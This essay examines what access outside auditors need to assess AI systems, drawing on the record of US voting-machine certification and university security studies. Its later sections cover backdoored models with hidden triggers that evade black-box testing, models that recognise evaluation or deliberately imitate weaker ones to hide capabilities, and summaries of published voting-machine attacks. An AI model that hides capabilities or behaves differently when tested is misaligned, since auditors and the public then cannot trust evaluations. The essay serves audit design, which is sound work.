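# What access external auditors need to assess an AI system: evidence from voting machines and source-code reviews

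## What auditors can be given, and why voting machines are a useful comparison

An external audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of its developer's claims about it, by people outside the company. Outsiders have long checked company accounts, food supplies and consumer goods in this way. AI auditing is newer, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI still gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than these other areas. They define an audit of a leading AI company as using "deep, secure access" to non-public material to check whether the company's safety and security claims are true and to assess its practices against the relevant standards.

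An auditor can find only what its access lets it see, and the developer usually decides how much access it gets. AI auditing is too new to provide much evidence about how useful each kind of access is. There is a longer record for American voting machines, which outside experts examined from 2003 on with almost every degree of access, from testing a finished machine to reading all of its source code.

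Developers also test their own models, with far more access than outsiders usually have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that a company's own teams can typically examine the model's internals and training process, trusted outside auditors get part of that access, and academics, campaigners and ordinary users can only use the product and observe its outputs. But internal testing lacks independence, and Brundage and colleagues describe it as companies "checking their own homework". The developer picks the tests, decides what counts as a pass and chooses which results to release, so a reader of the published summary cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

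### What there is to see

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. The weights determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them like text. When the model processes a request, it computes more numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the weights can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input or to a weight would change the output.

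Most developers add safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model returns. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter. Auditors can also be given access to the training data, the code that trains and runs the model, design documents, logs of what the system did in use, the results of the company's own tests, and staff, who may remember the reasons for choices that no document explains. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors the company's governance records and show them how it divides up its computing power.

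The usual names for different levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software and security testing and added two terms of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
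| Black-box | Inputs of its own choosing, and the outputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Steer attacks by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The means to run any procedure on the internals through the developer's interface, without copying the weights | Almost everything in the next row |
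| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Compute attacks from gradients, study what the model represents internally, train it further to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Review the data and the methods, aim tests at likely weak spots |

The boundaries between these levels of access are not sharp. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen data) as a white-box technique, but developers have offered a limited form of it to customers who never see the weights. It is simplest to call that limited form grey-box.

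Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access can add with the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With only black-box access, the auditor can hold many conversations, some as a conservative and some as a liberal, and report finding no pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the classifier fails, the model seems not to represent the user's politics, and so has no basis for pandering. This is stronger evidence than the conversations alone, but it isn't proof, because the classifier may simply be too crude to detect the difference. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

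Outside-the-box access is separate from this ladder, since an auditor can have all of a model's weights and still not know what went into making it. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse imagery that others had overlooked. Knowing how a developer worked also saves auditors effort. For example, if the people who rated the model's answers during training came from one narrow group, the auditor knows which biases to look for first.

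In ordinary software testing, white-box access means reading the source code, the program as its programmers wrote it. But the AI scheme counts source code as outside-the-box, because the code that trains and runs a model explains only a small part of what the model does.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that queries yield evidence about the particular system under audit, that the method works whatever is inside the system, and that giving outsiders query access is less risky than giving them the weights. It also claims that black-box results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that is true only if the auditor queries the same version that the public gets. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because black-box access could be the minimum for an informative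 audit and still be too little for a rigorous one.

### Five things that "access" mixes together

When a company says it gave outside experts access, "access" can mean at least five things, and the company can provide a lot of one while withholding another. The first is depth, which is how far into the model the auditor can go, from black-box to white-box. The second is information about everything around the model. Terms like "black-box" and "white-box" do not cover the other three: time, freedom to choose methods and the right to publish.

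Auditors need enough time because good tests are slow to build. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work properly. An auditor who gets the weights for a few days, without those settings, nominally has white-box access but may manage little more than a black-box test. The timing of an audit also matters, because AI systems change so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

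Auditors need to choose their own methods to investigate a system rather than merely confirm what the company has found. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, and to widen the scope when they find something odd, instead of validating an approach the company selected. Even with access to a model's weights, an auditor allowed to run only the developer's own benchmark would learn roughly what the developer already knew.

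Developers usually grant non-public access under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the timing, scope and release of the results. Some redaction (removing material from a report before it comes out) is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues accept summaries for the public as long as the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full text. Leaving out what the auditors could and could not do is harder to justify. Casper and colleagues regard openness about access and methods as necessary for interpreting any audit. A finding of "no serious problems" is stronger evidence if the auditors had the model's weights for a month than if they had a chat window for an afternoon.

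An auditor can have some of the five without the others. A university researcher testing a public chatbot has little depth of access and almost no information, but can spend a year on the work, try anything the terms of use allow, and publish everything. A contractor under a strict confidentiality agreement may see the whole system but be unable to tell anyone about it.

### How the United States approves voting machines

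Each American state chooses its own voting equipment, and for a long time the federal government did not test any of it. Instead, the National Association of State Election Directors, a non-federal body that received no federal funds, ran a qualification scheme, according to Roll Call's *The Facts About Voting System Test Labs* (2007). Private laboratories called Independent Testing Authorities checked machines against voluntary federal standards, and more than 40 states required this, according to *Independent Testing of Voting Systems*. *Sunlight on NASED ITA Reports* (Hall, 2009) describes the whole scheme as "completely secret". When a system passed, the public saw only an entry with a qualification number in a spreadsheet. Hall adds that the testing missed many serious vulnerabilities.

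In 2002 Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which created the Election Assistance Commission and made it responsible for voting-system standards and certification. Certification is the official approval of a system after an accredited laboratory has tested it. The full programme started in January 2007, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026). States don't have to take part, but most now require federal certification in whole or in part.

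The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) contains the current rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, assesses the laboratories, and the commission accredits them. A manufacturer applying for certification names one accredited laboratory, which it normally cannot change partway through. The laboratory writes a test plan, turns it into step-by-step test cases, sends both to the commission, runs the tests and reports the results. The core work includes source-code review, accuracy and volume tests, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. The commission uses this work to decide whether to certify the system.

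Vendors pay the laboratories that test their voting machines. The Election Assistance Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says this is because the commission has no legal authority to collect money from manufacturers for testing. *Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2007), testimony to a House of Representatives committee, argues that the arrangement gives laboratories a perverse incentive to pass machines so that vendors will hire them again. It also quotes one laboratory that had compared its relationship with its clients to a lawyer's. A bill that year would have had vendors pay into a fund and let the commission pick laboratories at random. Nearly two decades later, vendors still choose and pay the laboratories, but under certain conditions. A laboratory must refuse any payment that depends on the outcome, it may not test a system that it helped to develop, and nobody from the manufacturer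 may handle a machine under test without a laboratory employee present.

The commission now publishes test plans and test reports, but not source code, which it says the Trade Secrets Act forbids it to release. Even when a vendor publishes its own code, the results of the laboratory's review of that code can remain closed. VotingWorks makes voting machines with open-source software, and its director, Ben Adida, told Votebeat (2025) that anyone can review the code. *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (Bickley, 2026) covers work on the system at the laboratory SLI Compliance from December 2024 to June 2026. The report is public, but three of its attachments are marked "proprietary": the matrix of test cases, the test suites and the results of the source-code review.

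The Election Assistance Commission approved the test report for VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 in August 2026. According to its *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026), the commission judges whether testing was sufficient by reviewing the plan, the test cases, the material they produced and the report. Stella (2026), in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*, reports that in mid-September VotingWorks' system became the first open-source one to win federal certification. By then the commission had no commissioners, because President Trump had removed the last of them in July. Its staff can still certify machines, but nobody can change the requirements.

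### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Voting machines resemble AI systems in the ways that matter most to an auditor. The product is usually a trade secret, except at VotingWorks. The people with the most at stake, whether voters or the users and bystanders of AI systems, can't inspect it and must rely on someone who can. Certification laboratories, state officials, academics and experts in court cases have all examined voting machines. The terms of access for many of these reviews are on record, so we can compare what reviewers were allowed to do with what they found. This is seldom possible for AI audits because the contracts rarely become public.

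The main weakness of the comparison is that a voting program has a specified correct result. A stack of ballots has one right total, which a tester can work out beforehand and compare with the machine's total. Norden's testimony describes federal testing as "conformance" testing of whether a system responds as the guidelines prescribe. No one can write down the correct response to every request a general AI model might receive. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much safety research is based on the assumption that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

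Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were fair by another measure, calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Both sides could disagree while using the same data because they had never settled what the program was supposed to achieve, and more access would not have settled that.

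The gap is narrower for security. Norden argued that conformance testing was not enough for voting machines either, because a machine that counts correctly in normal use may still fail when someone attacks it, and no guideline can list every attack in advance. An examiner looking for those attacks has much the same task as an AI auditor looking for ways around a model's safeguards. Evidence from voting machines should therefore apply best to claims that nobody can make a system do X, and less well to claims that a model behaves as it should.

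A smaller difference is that even white-box access to an AI model may reveal less than source code revealed about voting machines. Programmers wrote the voting machines' source code for other programmers to read, while a model's weights are closer to a binary, the compiled form of a program, which a machine can run but people struggle to follow.

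## Testing a system only from the outside

Certification laboratories received whole voting systems, including the source code, but they based their approval mainly on running the machines and comparing the results with a list of requirements. In practice this is close to black-box testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AI developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access.

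### What the laboratories checked

The Federal Election Commission published the first national standards for voting equipment in 1990 and a second set in 2002. Wilkey (2007), then executive director of the Election Assistance Commission, described some of the 2002 requirements in a letter. A laboratory had to run a test election with prepared decks of ballots and follow the votes from the machine to the final report. It also had to run a 163-hour reliability test and check how transport, storage and electrical interference affected the equipment. Other requirements covered security, telecommunications and accessibility.

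The code review mostly checked style. The 2002 standards prescribed specific coding conventions, which "were obsolete almost immediately", according to *EAC Research Areas for the TGDC VVSG Recommendations* (2009), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standards also measured each module, a self-contained piece of a program, by its number of lines. Short modules are easier to read, but a program can follow all these rules and still let an attacker change votes.

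This helps explain why reviewers later found serious flaws in systems that had passed testing. In a 2006 draft, NIST conceded that the writers of a checklist can't anticipate every problem. ACCURATE, an academic research centre on voting technology, concluded from experience with electronic voting that the earlier standards and testing had failed to produce secure, accurate and verifiable systems.

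### The trouble at Ciber

Some laboratories also did the prescribed work badly. EFF, a digital-rights group, described Ciber as the largest laboratory testing software for American voting systems. In July 2006 Ciber and its partner Wyle applied to the Election Assistance Commission for interim accreditation. Wyle tested the devices that record votes, and Ciber tested the central software that combines the results. For at least the previous year, Ciber and reviewers working with it had also read the voting devices' code.

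Freeman (2006), in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, found that the testing laboratory Ciber had no standard test methods. It used tests the vendor had developed or wrote new ones for each product, so its work depended on the vendor's reading of the requirements. Its reports described too little for a reader to tell whether it had finished all the tests. Freeman compared them with Wyle's reports and found that neither laboratory had run certain tests, because each expected the other to do so.

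*Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007) recounts that in September the commission told Ciber to develop standard tests and forbade it to rely on a manufacturer's suggested test plans. A second visit in December showed real improvements, but a number of faults remained, and Ciber answered some of these with "TBD". In February 2007 the commission listed 31 points, a few of which needed no action, and still asked for test methods for accuracy, reliability, security and telecommunications. Ciber had replied that it was unaware of many of the requirements and had expected Wyle to cover them. The commission ended the application in June 2007. A year later NIST (2008) evaluated Ciber again and recommended accrediting it.

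The public did not learn of this until after voters had used the machines in the November 2006 election. The commission thought it improper to publish an unfinished assessment. According to Election Assistance Commission (2007), it released the documents in January 2007 only because Ciber had already given them to someone else. Another laboratory, SysTest, also had problems. It won interim accreditation in August 2006, but two years later federal assessors found that it was failing requirements. Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008) reports these findings and the commission's objection that SysTest had let a manufacturer play an inappropriate part in the testing.

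Ciber already had working systems and their source code, so more access would not have solved its problem. It lacked test methods of its own, and nobody else could check its work from its reports.

### Open-ended vulnerability testing

The committee that drafts the federal guidelines wanted experts to look for any weaknesses they could find, without following a script. NIST's *Open Ended Vulnerability Testing for Software Independent Voting Systems* (2007) set out a method, and *Chapter 5* of the August 2007 draft guidelines turned it into requirements. The team had to include at least three security experts and one person with eight years' experience running elections, and had to work on the system for at least 12 staff-weeks.

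The team would receive a working system that it could reconfigure, the design documents, the vendor's threat analysis, earlier test reports and the source code, so this form of attack testing was far from black-box. The team would get the code partly because it also had to look for sabotage, such as a "logic bomb", which does nothing until some condition sets it off. NIST expected to find sabotage by examining the code.

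In NIST's method, the team first studies the design and the code, then looks at what earlier testers did, because a poorly tested part of the system is a promising place to attack. Next, the members list every way they can think of to break in, without judging the ideas. They discard the ideas that earlier tests have disproved, rank the rest by likely damage and effort, and try the best ones. They then use the results to come up with new ideas and repeat the process.

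Under the draft, a system would fail if one person could break a security goal while everyone else followed the procedures. The team would not have to carry out an attack, only give a plausible account of how someone could use a flaw to change the outcome, stop people voting or reveal their votes. The team would also have to record the hours each member worked and every idea it considered, rejected or tested, which would have prevented reports like Ciber's.

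Cost was an obstacle from the start. Notes of a committee call published by NIST record an estimate of five or six people for six to eight weeks, at $250,000 to $500,000, and describe the expense as a problem for the commission and for state officials. Consistency was also a problem, because the team had to judge whether the vendor had considered all "significant threats". NIST warned in 2009 that laboratories would probably judge this differently unless they agreed on a list beforehand.

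The draft never took effect as written. When the commission adopted VVSG 2.0, a new version of the guidelines, in 2021, it asked the federal accreditation programme to require laboratories to show that they could do penetration testing. The laboratories met the new standard in late 2022. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026), every system submitted for certification since then has had to undergo such a test, even under the older guidelines. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 then made penetration testing a legal requirement.

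Penetration testing has therefore survived, but without many of the provisions in the 2007 draft. The act does not set minimum hours, entitle testers to source code or specify any finding that would block approval. It also requires the commission to vote on the laboratories that do this work, which it can't do while it has no commissioners. Free Speech For People, a campaign group, objects that the results are secret and that vendors don't have to fix the problems testers find. The group argues that a system with a severe weakness could still be certified as long as it meets the written requirements.

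### What a clean result proves

NIST and the 2007 draft both state that attack testing can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure in all cases. For faults that appear at random, simple mathematics is enough to calculate how much confidence a clean result justifies.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each query, and the queries are independent. The chance that n queries in a row all come back clean is

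(1 − p)^n

An auditor who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a run of luck became implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 3/n. If the rate were higher, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would have produced a failure.

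After 10,000 queries without a failure, the failure rate p could still be as high as 0.0003. At that rate, an AI service that answers 100 million queries a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

| Clean test queries | 95% upper bound on p | Failures a day this allows, at 100 million queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 1 |

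To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would have to run as many queries as the whole service handles in three days and check every answer. Thirty thousand failures a day would be harmless if they were clumsy sentences, but not if they were usable instructions for making a weapon. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how fast outsiders can query a commercial product may prevent them from getting statistically significant results.

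### When the bound does not apply

The calculation assumes that the test queries resemble real use. The 2007 draft made a similar assumption when it set statistical pass marks for accuracy and reliability, and it excluded any test that bypassed parts of the system that a real election would use. Testers can manage this for voting machines because they know roughly what a ballot looks like and what voters do with it. But users of a general AI model can type anything. Casper and colleagues point out that there are too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators have to guess which are relevant. An auditor also learns much less from ten thousand variations on one question than from ten thousand different questions.

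Testing from the outside also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A voting program could check its clock and cheat only on election day, and some AI models can recognise that they are being tested. Even an honest developer can weaken this assumption. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

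The first assumption fails if the system has a hidden trigger. For example, someone could build a system that misbehaves only when the input contains one particular 40-bit string, the length of five characters of ordinary text. There are about 1.1 trillion (2^40) such strings, so an auditor who tries 10,000 at random has about a one in 110 million chance of finding the right one. Trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take about 35 years, while the person who planted the trigger can activate it with one query.

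The 3/n bound is still correct for ordinary users, who will almost never set off the fault by accident. The danger comes from someone who knows the string, and the bound doesn't cover that person's queries because they are not a random sample. In a voting program, a reviewer with the source code might notice an odd comparison with a fixed string. Such a trigger is harder to find in an AI model's weights, because no line of readable code contains it.

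*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) extends this example to models whose behaviour depends on a hidden context that is rare in testing and more common in use. If the context has probability ε of appearing in each of m test queries, the auditor can expect to see it mε times. When that number is small, a safe model and an unsafe one will usually give identical test results, so any estimate of the risk must be badly wrong for at least one of them. The paper proves that the average error in the worse case is at least (5/24)δL, where δ is how often the context occurs in real use and L is the harm when it does.

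For example, suppose the context makes up one in 100,000 test queries but one in ten queries in real use. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. For one of the two models, the auditor's estimate of the failure rate will be off by at least two percentage points on average.

An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers faces the same barrier, because the answers give no clue about where to look next until a query hits the hidden context. The paper also gives a cryptographic version, in which the trigger relies on a "trapdoor" function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. In that version, no auditor with realistic computing power can tell the safe model from the unsafe one through queries.

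An auditor can get around these limits by looking inside the system. With a probe, a detector that reads the hidden context from the model's internals with better-than-chance accuracy, the auditor can measure the risk. The number of samples needed depends on the quality of the probe and the precision required, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. But it's hard to see how anyone would build a probe for a context that nobody has thought of.

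*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) is about a model that hides what it can do. An evaluator always sorts outputs into categories, such as right and wrong answers. If a capable model gets the same share of questions wrong as a weaker model would, an evaluator who looks only at the score can't tell them apart. Researchers had already trained models to imitate a weaker model's results in roughly this way. The paper suggests using finer categories or adding a source of information that the model doesn't control.

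These worst-case results show that passing black-box tests doesn't rule out a well-hidden fault, but they don't show how often real systems have one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* argues that the situation is "not exotic", because ordinary users differ so much that some will use a model in ways the tests barely covered. That seems right for accidental gaps, such as a language the testers hardly tried, but someone has to build a trapdoor on purpose.

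### The case for outside testing

Positive findings from outside tests remain reliable, because one bad output proves that the system can produce it, and other people can repeat the query to check. A tester observes what the system does, whereas someone who reads its code or studies its weights has to predict it. Running a deck of ballots with a known total gives about the most direct evidence possible for a claim such as "this machine adds up ballots correctly".

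Google made a stronger claim in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over its planned AI law. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about what a trained model does, but its argument doesn't apply to weights and activations.

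Outside testing is also cheap enough to repeat whenever a product changes, and once a product is public, testing it requires little cooperation from the vendor. A vendor can also invite anyone to attack its system, as Swiss Post did with its internet voting system in 2019. Before release, though, the auditor needs the developer's permission. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who has to wait for the commercial version can't warn anyone before release, and that the commercial version's safeguards may hide what the model can do.

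Developers can make black-box tests much more informative without revealing any weights. They can let the auditor query a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, switch off the filters around it, or show the reasoning it writes while working towards an answer. By comparing results with and without the filters, the auditor can work out which part of the system stopped a harmful answer. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information might be suitable for a minor update to an existing model, or for a new model that poses little systemic risk. They suggest grey-box access and substantially more information for a large jump in capabilities.

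## Examining a voting machine without its source code

Anyone who obtains a voting machine can open the case, copy the program from its memory chips and study the copy. The program is a binary, but a tool called a disassembler translates it into the processor's basic instructions, and a patient engineer can work out from these what the program does. This reverse engineering requires no help from the vendor and gives an examiner much more than black-box access, which only allows feeding the machine ballots and checking the totals.

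Between 2006 and 2009, three university teams published studies of American voting machines they had in their laboratories. None received source code or internal documents from the vendor, and each found a way to change the result of an election.

### Diebold's touchscreen machine

*Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine* (Feldman, Halderman and Felten, September 2006) described how to steal votes on a touchscreen machine that had more than 33,000 units in service. The three Princeton researchers had obtained one from a private party. They took out a chip, read the startup program stored on it and ran it through a disassembler. They then wrote an altered version that could copy the machine's whole internal memory to a card and restore it later, so they could experiment without risking their only machine.

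The worst flaw was that, when the machine started, it looked on the removable memory card for files with certain names and installed their contents as new system software without checking who had written them. An attacker therefore needed about a minute alone with the machine to install malicious software. The card slot was behind a locked door, but one member of the team could pick the lock in under ten seconds, and online shops sold the key, which was also used for office furniture and hotel minibars.

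The team wrote a program that moved votes from one candidate to another and altered both of the machine's stored records to match. The program did nothing while officials ran their pre-election tests. The team also built a virus that spread the program through the memory cards that election workers move between machines.

Diebold replied that security tape and numbered seals would reveal any tampering. The researchers pointed out on the blog Freedom to Tinker that their paper had already dealt with seals. It cited a study of a 2006 primary in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where more than 15% of polling places reported a problem with seals.

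Feldman and colleagues examined only version 4.3.15 of the voting software, which dated from 2002. They accepted that Diebold might have fixed some of the problems since, but advised treating later versions as insecure until independent experts had examined them.

### Diebold's optical scanner

Connecticut planned to count paper ballots with Diebold scanners in November 2006, and the distributor, LHS Associates, delivered one to the University of Connecticut for a state evaluation. Four computer scientists there, with four assistants, published the results a week before the election in *Security Assessment of the Diebold Optical Scan Voting Terminal* (Kiayias, Michel and colleagues, 2006). They relied on experiments with the equipment and examined its program in less depth than the Princeton team had.

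The team found that a laptop plugged into the scanner's serial port could download the entire contents of the scanner's memory card without a password. The contents included the supervisor's PIN in a disguised form, which the team learned to decode. By studying the messages between the scanner and the computer that normally sets up elections, the team also learned to imitate that computer and load a forged election. The attack took less than five minutes and left the memory card sealed in its slot.

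In a trial with ten ballots, the altered scanner swapped the totals of two candidates, who had received seven and five votes, and reported none of the three votes for a third. The attack software could also make the scanner print correct totals when it had counted only a few ballots or when the date was before the election, so a routine test would find nothing wrong. A hand count of the paper ballots after the election would still expose the fraud.

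Exploiting another flaw required no computing. An unobserved voter could stick two Post-it notes to a ballot, use them to pull it back out of the scanner, and feed it in again as often as time allowed. This was possible because a sensor was positioned at one side of the slot, which someone reading only the source code would probably never notice.

The team did not directly address the security of the chip that held the scanner's main program. Earlier that year, California had asked three experts to read part of the source code for the same version, 1.96.6. One reason was that the certification laboratories had not thoroughly reviewed the small programs stored on memory cards (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006, *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*). Kiayias and colleagues used one of these programs to hide their fraud, and credited the California review and the security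 researcher Harri Hursti with having already shown that these programs could be tampered with.

### The AVC Advantage

Buncombe County in North Carolina bought its AVC Advantage machines from Sequoia for $5,200 each in 1997. Ten years later it sold them on a website for government surplus, where Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, bought five for $82 in total. The seller asked only for his name and contact details.

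*Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) describes how six researchers from three universities developed an attack on this equipment. (A DRE, or direct-recording electronic machine, stores votes in computer memory.) Two of them first traced the wiring on the circuit boards with a bright light, a magnifying glass and a simple electrical tester, and disassembled part of the program. After about six person-weeks, they had written a specification of how the hardware worked. A student used it to build a simulator that ran the voting program on an ordinary computer, and the team developed the attack in the simulator.

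The AVC Advantage was better protected than Diebold's touchscreen machine. It kept its program on read-only chips, and the hardware halted the processor if it tried to run instructions from anywhere else, so an attacker couldn't load a new program from a cartridge. But the team found that one routine for reading cartridges accepted more data than it had room for. The excess overwrote the value the processor used to find its next instructions. With carefully chosen data, the team could make the processor jump between short fragments of the machine's own program in an order that produced entirely different behaviour. This technique, called return-oriented programming, dates from 2007, about two decades after Sequoia's machine was designed.

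In the finished attack, someone with access to the machine the night before an election inserts a prepared cartridge and appears to switch the machine off. The machine actually runs on its battery overnight and lets people vote normally the next day. After the polls close, it moves half of one candidate's votes to another. The attack worked the first time the team tried it on a real machine, but they hadn't found a way to turn off the light behind the operator's display.

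The project took less than 16 person-months, and Checkoway and colleagues estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000. They studied version 5.00D and did not know whether the newer version that New Jersey used still had the flaw.

### The same model with its source code

Appel had meanwhile examined that newer version, 9.00H, with the source code. He was an expert witness for a group suing New Jersey over its paperless machines, and in 2008 the judge ordered the state to provide machines and code, under a protective order negotiated after Sequoia objected. Six experts had 30 days to examine them. *Insecurities and Inaccuracies of the Sequoia AVC Advantage 9.00H DRE Voting Machine* (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2008) and a later paper by the same team list several dozen flaws.

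The main attack in the report was to replace one of the machine's memory chips with one that contained a vote-stealing program. Appel could swap the chip in seven minutes, including picking the lock. Two of the experts wrote the program in about two days, using the source code as a guide.

The team said it had asked for the source code because reverse engineering would have added several weeks. It based this on the earlier work with the surplus machines, in which two researchers had needed about two person-weeks to analyse 35 kilobytes of the program. Version 9 had 320 kilobytes, and the team estimated that reverse engineering it would take about 25 person-weeks. For six people, that is just over four weeks, so without the source code the team might have spent almost all of the 30 days the court allowed learning how the program worked.

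Some of the flaws depended on the code more than others. Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues describe the evidence for each flaw in *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine*, so we can separate the flaws on that basis.

| Finding | Main evidence | What the source code added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping one chip lets an attacker steal votes | Opening the machine and studying its program | Time saved on reverse engineering |
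| The machine can appear to accept a vote that it does not record | Using the machine | Nothing essential |
| A bug gave some primary voters the wrong party's ballot | Election printouts and experiments | Confirmation of the cause |
| A faulty message from the audio-voting unit can crash the main program | Studying the program | A quicker search |
| No digital signature protects the recorded votes | Searching the program | A complete search within the time available |
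| The certification laboratory's code review was superficial | Comparing its report with the code | Essential evidence |

The wrong-ballot bug was discovered without any code review. After the February 2008 presidential primary, a county clerk noticed that some machines had counted more votes in one party's primary than it had voters. Sequoia then explained which sequence of buttons caused the error, and the experts confirmed the explanation from the code and by experiment.

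In another case, the code helped the experts determine which of two records was right. One machine in Camden County printed a total of 30 votes, but its cartridge contained 29. The code showed that the machine added each vote to its internal memory first and then to the cartridge. The experts concluded that the machine had lost contact with the cartridge between these two steps, so the printout was more accurate than the cartridge's figure, which the county had used.

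The finding about digital signatures is different because it concerns something missing. A digital signature is a code, computed with a secret key, that reveals whether anyone has altered a file. Sequoia's security overview claimed that the machine protected its vote totals with digital signatures, but the experts searched the source code and found that it did not. Someone who had disassembled only a tenth of the program could not have ruled out signatures in the rest.

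Only the judgement on the laboratory, and a related one on Sequoia's programming, strictly required the source code. The laboratory had objected mostly to matters such as missing comments (the notes programmers leave for each other), and a binary doesn't contain comments. The experts could follow changes in the source code by at least a dozen people between 1987 and 2005.

Sequoia rejected the report's conclusions. According to Computerworld's *Study rips US e-voting machines as easily hackable*, the company complained that the researchers had removed factory security hardware before testing the machine.

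### Finding a flaw and ruling out others

Appel and colleagues called source code "simply a shortcut" and wrote that someone without it could have found the security vulnerabilities they described. They were arguing that Sequoia could not protect its machines by keeping the code secret, so they only had to show that an attacker could do without it. Auditors may still need the code, because to vouch for a machine they have to be reasonably sure that no serious flaw remains, which takes more than finding the one working flaw an attacker needs.

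A simple model shows how far apart these two tasks are. Suppose a program contains k serious flaws, scattered at random, and an examiner has time to study a fraction c of it and recognises every flaw in that part. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − c)^k

An examiner who gets through 35 of 320 kilobytes has studied about 11% of the program. If there are ten flaws, the chance of finding at least one is 69%, and with 36 flaws it is 98%. But if there is only one, the chance is 11%, so an examiner who finds nothing has learned little about whether the flaw exists. Real examiners do better because they start with the parts most likely to be weak, but they also overlook flaws in code they have read.

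This is why examiners needed only the machine itself to show that these products were unsafe. Some of the flaws came from the hardware, so good code elsewhere could not have made up for them. The studies give much less support for concluding that a machine has few flaws, or that it is safe once the vendor has fixed the reported ones.

New Jersey responded to the chip-swapping attack by adding seals to the cover over the circuit board. Over the following months, Appel and another expert defeated one set of seals after another. Even perfect seals would not have stopped the attack that Checkoway and colleagues published in 2009 on the version of the machine they studied, because that attack did not involve removing the cover.

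Source code did not give full assurance either. The two AVC Advantage teams each found a different place where the program accepted too much data. The team without source code found the more dangerous flaw, which let it take over the machine. The New Jersey team, which had the source code, could use its flaw only to crash or restart the program. Sequoia may have removed the dangerous flaw before version 9, or the New Jersey team may have missed it. The New Jersey team also saw possible weaknesses in the way the machine read ballot definitions, but did not have time to develop them into attacks. Despite the court's order, it never received all the source code for the audio-voting unit, so it copied the compiled programs from the unit's memory and examined those.

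Although Feldman and colleagues succeeded without the source code, they wrote that researchers could contribute more if vendors published more about their designs. They also wrote that only "a competent and thorough security analysis" could give any confidence that a system would resist realistic attacks.

The effort spent on the 2006 studies is also a poor guide to how much work it takes to examine a machine without source code, because both teams drew on what others had learned from the code. Checkoway and colleagues note that the Princeton team could compare its machine's behaviour with a leaked version of the code that another group had analysed. The Connecticut team had the published results of California's review. Someone starting with an unfamiliar product should expect to spend closer to the 16 person-months that the AVC Advantage took.

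### Getting a machine, and having time to study it

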